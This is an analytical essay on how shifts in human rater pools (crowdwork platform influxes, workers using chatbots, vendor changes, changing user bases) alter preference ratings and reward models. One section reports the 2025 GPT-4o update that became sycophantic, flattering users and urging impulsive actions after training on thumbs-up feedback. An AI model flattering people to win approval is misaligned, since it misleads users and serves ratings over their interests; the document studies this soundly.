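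A researcher quoted by Futurism estimated that 85% of participants in some studies were women, with an average age of about 21. The same researcher saw the platform's count of American participants rise from 40,000 to 80,000. That increase exceeds Prolific's own figure for new sign-ups, so the two counts probably measure different things. According to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), the influx disrupted about 4,600 studies, around a third of those active, although the company thought most could be salvaged. Prolific had never actively balanced its samples by demographic group, and almost three weeks passed before a psychologist publicly linked the skew to the video.

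The effect of such an influx on ratings depends on how differently the newcomers judge. If women scored the same outputs an average of 4 points higher than men on a 100-point scale, going from 50% to 75% women would raise the mean by 1 point. The change in age could add to this or offset it. The reports on Prolific document who answered, so any effect on ratings of AI outputs is an inference.

### Workers who answer with language models

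A worker can keep the same account and demographic profile but hand the work to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated from keystroke logs and a text classifier that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers on a summarising task used a language model.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, admitting only Americans with an approval rate above 98%. They suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. They suspected anyone who reported using one, who pasted text into the survey at least once per open question, or who both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere.

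With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 19% for Prolific and from 71% to 91% for Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk interval may be too narrow, because 40.8% of the participants there had closely related IP addresses and some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a model. The gap between platforms is large enough to remain credible despite these problems. The apparent rise on Mechanical Turk since 2023 is less certain, because the tasks and methods differed.

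Several common quality checks would have missed the suspected users. They took no less time than other participants, and on Prolific all of them denied using AI. A simple reading question worked better, with 67.4% of suspected users answering correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but the fall from four people to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question.

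These figures concern written answers. A rater comparing two chatbot outputs could copy both into another chatbot and click on the one it selects. Because the rater pastes nothing into the rating form, a test that looks for pasted text would miss this. How often raters do this is unknown.

If raters often copy a chatbot's verdicts, they can agree with each other more while their ratings reflect human judgment less. Suppose that two people agree on 73% of pairs, that a person and the chatbot also agree on 73%, and that the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If 30% of raters copy its verdicts, overall agreement rises to about 75%, and if 80% do, it rises to about 90%. The developer would then be paying people for the verdicts of an LLM judge whose version it doesn't know, and an update to that chatbot could change the ratings even if the workforce stayed the same.

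### Vendors and contractors

A developer that buys ratings from a labelling company can replace thousands of raters by switching to another company. In June 2025 Meta acquired 49% of Scale AI, one of the companies through which OpenAI had hired InstructGPT's raters, so Meta's competitors now depended on a supplier that Meta partly owned. Google, Scale's largest client, paid $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had allocated $200 million for 2025. It planned to leave Scale and was talking to other vendors, according to a Reuters report summarised by Verdict.

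Press reports are a poor guide to when the labels changed. On 16 June, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days later, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported a spokesperson's explanation that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that the wind-down had begun before the Meta deal. heise online's *After Meta entry* puts OpenAI's decision several months earlier. Tests that look for a break in OpenAI's models in June 2025 may therefore be using the wrong month.

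xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 generalist annotators on Friday 12 September 2025, and its rater pool changed within a few hours. The annotation team's Slack channel had more than 1,500 members that afternoon and just over 1,000 by the evening, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that xAI had promised to pay the laid-off annotators until the end of November, so dating the change from payroll records would place it about 11 weeks too late.

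The team had also grown by about 700 people since February of that year, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, and xAI now promised ten times as many specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. It had paused that hiring by June 2026, according to *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026), but this is a brief item that deserves less weight than the reports of the layoffs.

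Doctors may notice errors in a medical answer that generalists would miss, so their ratings may track correctness more closely. The reports on xAI and Scale don't include the ratings from before and after the changes that would be needed to test this. Even with xAI's own data, a comparison would be difficult if specialists receive harder prompts than the generalists did, because the outputs would have changed along with the raters.

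By 2026 some vendors were recruiting professionals project by project. One of them, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, follows a writer who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project without being told who the client was. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor soon offered her different work, grading chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The onboarding call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

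One worker's experience can't show how common this is. But if projects turn over this quickly, a client can keep the same vendor and still get different raters from one month to the next, so the client needs a pseudonymous worker ID on every rating as well as the vendor's name. The cancelled project also involved writing ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. If developers give such criteria to an LLM judge, a change in who writes them can shift the judge's standards.

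### Users as raters

When a product's users supply the ratings, the rater pool changes with the audience. The economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that roughly 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a study by Deming and the company's economists, reports that among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

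The trend has continued more slowly. OpenAI now publishes monthly figures from an automatic classification of a million messages. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines these figures. People with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English by June 2026.

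The gender figure changed by less than 0.4 percentage points a month on average, compared with 25 points within weeks at Prolific. No single month would stand out as a break, but such changes can add up to considerable drift over two years.

The tasks changed even more than the people. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total, and help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Some programmers may have moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which isn't included in the data. Either way, a reward model trained on feedback from 2024 would have learned from a different mix of requests than users send now.

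These numbers are only an indirect guide to the rater pool. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the company estimates gender from first names and has ages only for users who report them. More importantly, the figures count everyone who sends a message, but only some of them click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If most clicks come from long-standing users, the rater pool may have changed much less than the user base.

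### The GPT-4o update

A developer can also make its users raters by training on their feedback. OpenAI used more of this feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, that the problem was clear by 27 April, and that the company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

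The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and data freshness, and OpenAI gave no results from removing one change at a time.

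*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, states the cause more firmly. It says OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI did say in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but its longer account presents the clicks as one of several possible contributors.

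Calling the episode a change of raters is a further interpretation. Users' clicks gained influence over training, but OpenAI does not say whose judgments the primary signal represented. Overoptimisation of the combined reward could also explain the behaviour, with or without a change of raters.

The failure of the pre-release checks is better documented. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal encouraged, while the expert testers applied a different standard.

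### Records that would date a change

Most of these records are hard to reconstruct later, so a team has to start keeping them before anything seems wrong.

| Kind of change | How abrupt | Is the date known? | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers hiding their location | Weeks to months | Roughly, in hindsight | IP address and location for each session |
| Sudden influx to a platform | Days | Yes, once someone finds the cause | Sign-up date and demographics for each rater |
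| Workers using language models | Unclear, probably gradual | No | Copying, pasting and tab switches, plus repeated checks |
| Switch of vendor | Hours to months | By the client; press dates can mislead | Vendor, project and worker ID on each rating |
| Generalists replaced by specialists | Hours for layoffs, longer for hiring | Usually, by the employer | Each rater's field and first and last rating |
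| Change in a product's audience | Months to years | No single date | Monthly make-up of the users who give feedback |
| User feedback added to training | One model update | By the developer | Sources and weights of the reward signals in each version |

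## How much ratings depend on who the raters are

When the make-up of a rater pool changes, the average rating moves by the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in their shares. Suppose two groups rate the same outputs and their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. (The standard deviation is roughly how far a single rating typically lies from the average.) If one group's share of the pool rises from 30% to 60% at the other's expense, the pooled average moves by

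$$(0.60 - 0.30) \times 0.2 = 0.06$$

standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the gap is 5 points and the average moves by 1.5. Product audiences usually change more slowly than this. The share of ChatGPT messages from people with typically feminine names rose by about 10 percentage points in two years, which would move the average by half a point if the gap were the same.

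Published estimates of the gap range from nothing detectable to more than three times the 0.2 in this example. They vary partly because people rated different things and partly because researchers analysed the ratings differently.

### Preferences between chatbots

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the survey platform Prolific had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and pick the better one or call a tie. Participants chose their own topics, and both chatbots received the same messages. The study covered 28 models and 22 demographic groups, with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons from each group.

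A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. For example, Mistral's model Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are close together, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of the movement must be noise. But the groups were of similar size, so noise doesn't easily explain why the figure for age is about twice the others. Younger and older people may also have asked about different things, which is a more serious complication. If so, giving all raters the same prompts would remove part of the difference. Prolific also sells access to demographically selected participants, so it benefits from the conclusion that demographics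 matter.

Older participants also called ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% in the youngest group. If the rater pool gets older, two models could therefore look more alike even if neither has changed.

Differences within a country can be at least as important as differences between groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Two of the responses expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular, and a third took a balanced position between them. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction.

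Zhang and colleagues had selected those responses to differ in values, and ordinary model outputs differ much less. When they sampled four responses to the same prompt from a language model in the usual way, the set included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. A religious and a secular rater who both see four secular answers may well pick the same one, so a study of ordinary outputs can find no difference between groups that want different things. The difference could then appear when a developer starts testing more varied outputs, even if the raters stay the same.

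Other studies of preferences found little or no difference between groups of people. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred chatbot responses used slightly less human-like language overall, and that in the PRISM dataset this preference did not vary significantly with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found differences in what people ask for. Men were less likely than women to want friendship and love from AI (a regression coefficient of −0.125), with smaller differences for politeness (−0.056) and creativity (−0.041).

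In the most detailed null result, different groups of raters preferred similar advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on 2,262 dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit the fear to an anxious team. One action in each dilemma expressed a trait, such as empathy, and the other went against it. American and English raters both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time, while women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gaps between sizeable groups were about five or six percentage points. For example, raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 35 to 44 chose it 42% of the time. Raising the younger group's share of the raters from 30% to 60% at the older group's expense would move the average by 1.5 points.

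These rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If younger raters favour empathy in one dilemma and older raters favour it in another, the two groups can disagree on both and still have equal rates. The study is therefore good evidence against a general leaning in any group but weaker evidence that the groups agree on individual dilemmas. Also, most of its raters were American or British.

A null result from a small sample is weaker evidence that ratings don't depend on who the raters are. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant effect of location, language or experience on whether 57 participants preferred answers edited to reduce risks, even though one language group was 40% more likely to prefer them. A sample of that size could easily miss a gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

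### Ratings of safety and offensiveness

Most research on rater demographics concerns harmful content. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses DICES, a dataset in which 252 people in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations, with between 60 and 104 raters for each. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Ratings depended on the combination of ethnicity and gender, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded more strongly than others to how harmful a conversation was. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the result for that group needs repeating.

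Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that the link between raters' backgrounds and beliefs and the ratings they give depends on the kind of content. According to Homan and colleagues, 641 people rated 15 social media posts in one part of that study, and 173 people rated about 600 posts in another. Raters' backgrounds and beliefs correlated with whether they called anti-Black posts offensive, but less with their ratings of vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, add that conservative raters in Sap's study gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity scores than other raters did, and posts in African American English higher ones. If a vendor's workforce became more conservative, scores could therefore fall for anti-Black posts and rise for posts in African American English while the overall average stayed the same.

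A common tool for such data is the multilevel model, which allows for the fact that each person rates many items and each item has many raters. In its simplest form it splits every rating into four parts:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The term $u_i$ is the person's tendency to give high or low ratings, $v_j$ is the item's tendency to receive them, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. Adding age, gender or ethnicity to the model shows how much of the spread in $u_i$ these labels account for.

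Leaving out $u_i$ can make a group difference look far more certain than it is. In 2023 Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens published POPQUORN, which includes about 13,000 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments by 262 people, and reported significant demographic effects. Their model had a term for each comment but not for each rater. Maurer and colleagues reproduced the analysis, then added the rater term, and none of the demographic effects remained significant.

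The estimated differences themselves barely changed. Raters aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points lower than the comparison group on a five-point scale in both versions, but the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.159. The simpler model had treated 50 ratings from one harsh person as if they came from 50 harsh people. Standard errors in such data grow by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

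where $m$ is the number of ratings per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variation, after allowing for the comments, that lies between people. The factor here was 3.6 and $m$ was about 50, so $\rho$ is roughly 0.24. Each person's 50 ratings were worth about four independent ones. POPQUORN therefore doesn't establish an age difference, but it doesn't rule one out either, since the corrected 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points.

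*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) fitted multilevel models with the rater term to eight datasets. It tested standard demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) and, separately, the rater's cultural zone, which groups countries by their history and World Values Survey answers. The percentages below show how much each set of labels reduced the variance between raters.

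| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Demographics | Cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 636 | Safety of generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | Stereotypes in generated images | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | about 1,300 | Safety of their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | 119 | Safety of provoked chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | 505 | Hate speech | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
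| D3 | about 4,300 | Offensive comments | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | about 1,000 | Toxic comments | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | about 1,400 | Severity of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The reductions average 5.25% for demographics and 5.08% for cultural zone, but the cultural zone average drops to 3.2% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so it is hard to separate the effect of the raters' culture from that of the images. Cultural zone still improved predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets.

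A 5% reduction in variance is small and leaves most of the difference in raters' harshness unexplained. If raters' personal averages typically differ by 10 points, accounting for the labels reduces that difference to about 9.7.

### Predicting individual raters

In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues added layers for demographic groups to a model that predicts individual annotators' ratings. The layers did not improve its predictions compared with giving it only the annotator's identity. If demographics strongly shaped ratings, information about a rater's group should help predict that person's ratings. The team related the result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual will do from the average of a group.

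Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) followed up with a larger language model and more data in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and earlier researchers had reported significant demographic effects on all five. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, giving the model each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. An arbitrary ID number for each person helped much more, and adding the demographic details to the ID gave no further gain.

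Adding the profile to the text made almost no difference for people the model had not seen. The small gain for people it had seen came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, so the model had probably used the profile to identify individuals. The profile helped little when several people shared it.

The test on unfamiliar people resembles a change of vendor, where the client may know the new workers' demographics but has none of their past ratings. It suggests that the client can't use demographics to predict how a particular worker will rate. But the test measured how often the model predicted individual ratings correctly, and a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation in a group's average would hardly affect that measure.

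Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model makes each prediction using specialised subnetworks chosen partly by the rater's demographics. It predicted toxicity ratings better than several alternatives, including Orlikowski's approach, and did the same for most demographic groups on ratings of offensiveness and of doctors' communication with patients. It had no such advantage on the DICES safety ratings, where demographics were least predictive and Orlikowski's model did best.

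The comparison doesn't show how much demographics alone helped, because the new model also learned about individual raters, and between 40% and 92% of the raters in the test data had appeared in training. The model improved most clearly on toxicity, where this overlap was lowest, so having seen the same raters before probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Some of the rest may come from using the labels in a better way.

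### Why a real difference can explain so little

A group difference can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting individuals. If a share $p$ of raters belongs to one group and the rest to another, and their averages differ by $d$ standard deviations, group membership accounts for a fraction

$$p(1-p)d^2$$

of the total variance. For two equal groups that differ by 0.2 standard deviations, this is 1%. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group gives the higher rating only about 56% of the time. But individual differences largely cancel in an average over thousands of raters, while the difference between the groups remains.

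The same formula can convert published variance shares into gaps between groups. Demographics explained about 5% of the variance between raters in Saakyan and colleagues' datasets. If differences between raters make up a quarter of all variation, as in the POPQUORN calculation, demographics explain about 1.3% of the total. Two groups of equal size would produce that share if their average ratings differed by 0.22 standard deviations, so the gap of 0.2 in the opening example is a reasonable guess for a typical case. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different datasets.

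Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Hu and Collier in which annotator characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in every dataset examined. An effect close to that limit could still shift average ratings when the raters change. If the difference between two equal-sized groups explained 10% of the variance, their average ratings would be 0.63 standard deviations apart. Raising one group's share of the raters from 30% to 60% would then move the overall average by about 0.19 standard deviations, or almost 5 points on the 100-point scale.

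Variance shares also understate differences that involve a small group. Suppose 5% of raters come from one country and score a full standard deviation lower than the rest. That difference accounts for less than 5% of the variance, but if a vendor expands in that country and the group grows to half of all raters, the average rating falls by 0.45 standard deviations.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) shows, in a single dataset, that one group of raters can differ greatly from another even when demographics explain little of the overall variation in labels. When people labelled tweets as sexist or not, 92% of the variation was between tweets, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. Gender and age had no significant effect, but the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only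 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group called a tweet sexist half the time, African annotators would be expected to do so about 6% of the time.

### Attitudes and experience

People of the same age, gender and ethnicity can disagree widely about what counts as harmful. Maurer and colleagues looked for effects of rater characteristics in four datasets on harmful language, using a method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The largest dataset contains toxicity ratings of social media comments. There, the only characteristics with a clear effect in all three samples were the rater's own views on the comment, such as whether a website should remove it. These views are so close to the toxicity rating that they are hardly a separate cause of it.

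Their analysis of D3, which also records raters' moral values, gives better evidence that attitudes matter. They randomly split its roughly 4,300 raters into halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. How much importance raters gave to protecting others from harm was the only rater characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves.

About 50% of the effects found appeared in both halves. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the threshold in one half by chance. Even so, a company that matches a new vendor's raters to the old ones on age, gender and country shouldn't assume that the new raters will respond to the same items in the same way.

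Experience can also affect ratings. A 2021 study of 17,280 raters by Kumar and colleagues, described by Homan and colleagues, found that people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call posts toxic. If that reflects habituation, a team that has moderated content for years may be more lenient than newcomers from the same demographic groups. However, the study compared different people rather than following the same people as their experience grew.

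### Topics with large gaps

Groups of raters can differ little on average and still disagree strongly about a few items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad cultural groups and called an item sensitive if only one group would probably judge it unsafe. In most datasets, roughly 10% of items were sensitive. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from a more traditional group found it offensive, but none of the eight from the more secular group did.

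The 10% figure is uncertain because the definition required only three raters from a group. When raters are evenly divided about an item, so few raters can make a group look different by chance. Under a stricter threshold, the figure fell to about 3%.

Some differences between groups of raters extend beyond the topics where one would expect them. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of generated images, women gave higher harm scores than men, and the gap stayed almost the same after 350 sexual and gender-related items were removed. With a general difference in severity like this, changing the mix of raters would shift the average score on most content, not only on items about the group in question.

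One conversation from DICES shows how much a large gap can matter. The user mentioned looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the American raters, 36% of 25 White raters and 70% of 23 Black raters called the exchange unsafe. In a pool made up only of these two groups, raising the share of Black raters from 30% to 60% changes the overall figure from

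$$0.7 \times 36\% + 0.3 \times 70\% = 46\%$$

to

$$0.4 \times 36\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 56\%$$

A developer who labels conversations by majority vote would now record this one as unsafe.

The 34-percentage-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 60. It is probably not typical, because Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration. But if a tenth of conversations had gaps this large and the rest had none, the change in the pool would move the unsafe rate by 10 points on that tenth and by only 1 point overall.

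### LLM judges also resemble some groups more than others

An LLM judge's ratings can also match some groups of people more closely than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared ratings from 23 open-weight models with those from 971 human annotators on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness of 7,210 texts. Most models matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones, and all matched college-educated annotators more closely than those with a high-school education. The models matched men and women about equally well.

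For models trained to follow instructions, the difference in fit between White and Black annotators was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. To close a gap that size, a model would have to move about a fifth of its predicted ratings by one step on the five-point scale. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group tended to bring them closer to majority groups but further from minority groups.

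If a vendor hires more Black raters, an unchanged judge that fits White raters better will therefore appear to have become less accurate.

### Comparing groups is not the same as following a pool

Nearly all of these studies compare groups at a single point in time. Applying their results to a changing pool requires assuming that newcomers rate like existing raters from the same groups. The young women who joined Prolific after a TikTok video may have differed from those already using it, for example in how much care they took or how often they had used chatbots. Reweighting the ratings by age and gender would correct only for the change in each group's share of the pool.

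Demographic records also contain errors. Saakyan and colleagues note that people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a crowdwork platform. Such errors usually make group differences look smaller than they are. A change in pay rules could also change the recorded demographics of a rater pool even if the raters stay the same.

A difference between groups' ratings doesn't show what caused it. Raters can disagree about safety because some misunderstand the task, because the instructions are ambiguous, or because people hold different values (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*). If a new group reads an ambiguous rule differently, rewriting the rule may remove much of a gap that looked cultural.

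DICES comes closest to recording a change of rater pool. In its first phase, 96 people rated 990 conversations, with an uneven mix of American and Indian raters on each one. In the second phase, a group of 96 rated the same conversations, with equal numbers from each country. Only 13 people took part in both phases. Homan and colleagues combined the phases to study demographic groups, but anyone with the individual ratings could compare the two pools directly.

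Even that comparison would show only whether the ratings changed. Detecting a break also requires a separate measure of the target, which most studies of offensiveness or preference lack. DICES has one for another 350 conversations, which a trust and safety expert also labelled. If the expert's judgement is the target, those conversations can show which groups of raters match it best, and so whether changing each group's share of the raters would bring the ratings closer to it or further away.

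## Whether a reward model trained on one pool fits another

A gap between two groups' ratings doesn't show how much accuracy a reward model will lose when one group replaces the other. Training merges thousands of comparisons into one scoring rule, and Raj points out that this rule fits an average rater who may not resemble any real rater. If the new raters' average is close to the old raters' average, the model can stay accurate even if individuals differ a lot.

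In the best-known test, from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data was left out of training slightly less accurately than those of the training labellers (69.6% against 72.4%). The 2.8-point drop is probably real, but a change of vendor would probably cause a larger one, because all these labellers had passed the same screening test and worked for the same researchers, who answered their questions in a shared chat room.

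The second group of labellers, who were unscreened and had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. This is weak evidence that the two groups had similar tastes. The largest InstructGPT model won about 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and raters with quite different tastes could still agree on such an easy choice.

### Accuracy and agreement

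No model can match every rater when raters contradict each other, so an accuracy of 69.6% means little without their rate of agreement. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That figure is not the ceiling for a reward model, though. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the more popular response in a pair, two random raters agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

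while a model that always picks the popular response matches a random rater with probability $p$, which is at least as high.

If every pair divided raters in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would imply that the majority share $p$, which is also the best possible accuracy, is 83.6%. If raters were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be only 72.6%. The true ceiling lies between these extremes, so InstructGPT's reward models were between almost at the ceiling and 11 points below it. Estimating the ceiling more precisely requires several ratings of each pair.

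The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how often the raters agree with each other, so it can change with the pool. The unscreened labellers agreed 77.3% of the time, which puts the best possible accuracy for them between 77% and 87%. A reward model that scored 72% with both groups would therefore be further below the maximum for the unscreened group. Conversely, accuracy can fall because the new raters disagree more among themselves, even if their majority verdicts are the same as before.

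### Raters in seven countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh et al. (2026) came closer to testing a real change of pool. They tested two open reward models trained on broad preference data on ratings from PRISM participants in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They then fine-tuned each model on one country's ratings at a time and tested it on ratings from other people in that country.

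The smaller model, from the OpenAssistant project, averaged 58.6% before fine-tuning, ranging from 51.6% in Mexico to 64.1% in South Africa. Fine-tuning raised the average to 62.1%, with a gain of 9.3 points in Mexico and a loss of 2.3 in South Africa. The larger model, Tülu 3, averaged 62.6% before fine-tuning and gained only 0.3 points.

A stronger general model did about as well without local ratings as the weaker one did with them, so some of the weaker model's errors probably had little to do with nationality. The gain from fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the model could learn what PRISM conversations look like as well as what Mexicans prefer. Fine-tuning on the same number of ratings from another country would separate these two effects. The samples are also small. Countries needed only about 20 participants to qualify, and 15% of participants went into the test set,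 so a country with 25 participants would have about four in the test set.

Comparisons between whole datasets are even harder to interpret. For example, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on datasets such as HelpSteer3 and tested them on UltraFeedback. The prompts and outputs changed along with the source of the labels, so the results can't isolate the effect of the raters.

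### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model may fit some groups better than others before any raters change. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models survey-style questions and recorded the score each model gave to each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population answering the survey, and compared them with real people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the fit with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models.

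Fit varied more between models than between groups, but the groups mostly ranked in a similar order across models. On 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings of 60 demographic groups was 0.67. The models best fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did not remove these biases.

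Converting the scores to percentages makes the results less certain. Doubling all of a model's scores doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, but it makes the percentages more extreme, so the fit partly depends on an arbitrary scale. A model with small score differences will also appear to fit any group whose answers are evenly spread. Three of the seven models came from OpenAssistant, so their similar rankings are not independent evidence. People's survey answers may also be a poor guide to which chatbot replies they prefer.

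### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how group differences in ratings affect the behaviour of models trained on them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. They then fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the outputs.

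| Raters compared | Quality rated | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | Men 18% lower | Women's models 0.035 lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher | Liberals' models 0.049 higher |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants 44% higher | White participants' models 0.046 higher |

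The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably differences in odds. On that reading, if half of White participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would agree.

The differences between the trained models were small, as were some of the effects of training. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083. The gender difference was about a seventh of the toxicity effect, while the political and ethnic differences were more than half of the emotional-awareness effect. The differences appeared only in the quality used for training. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity.

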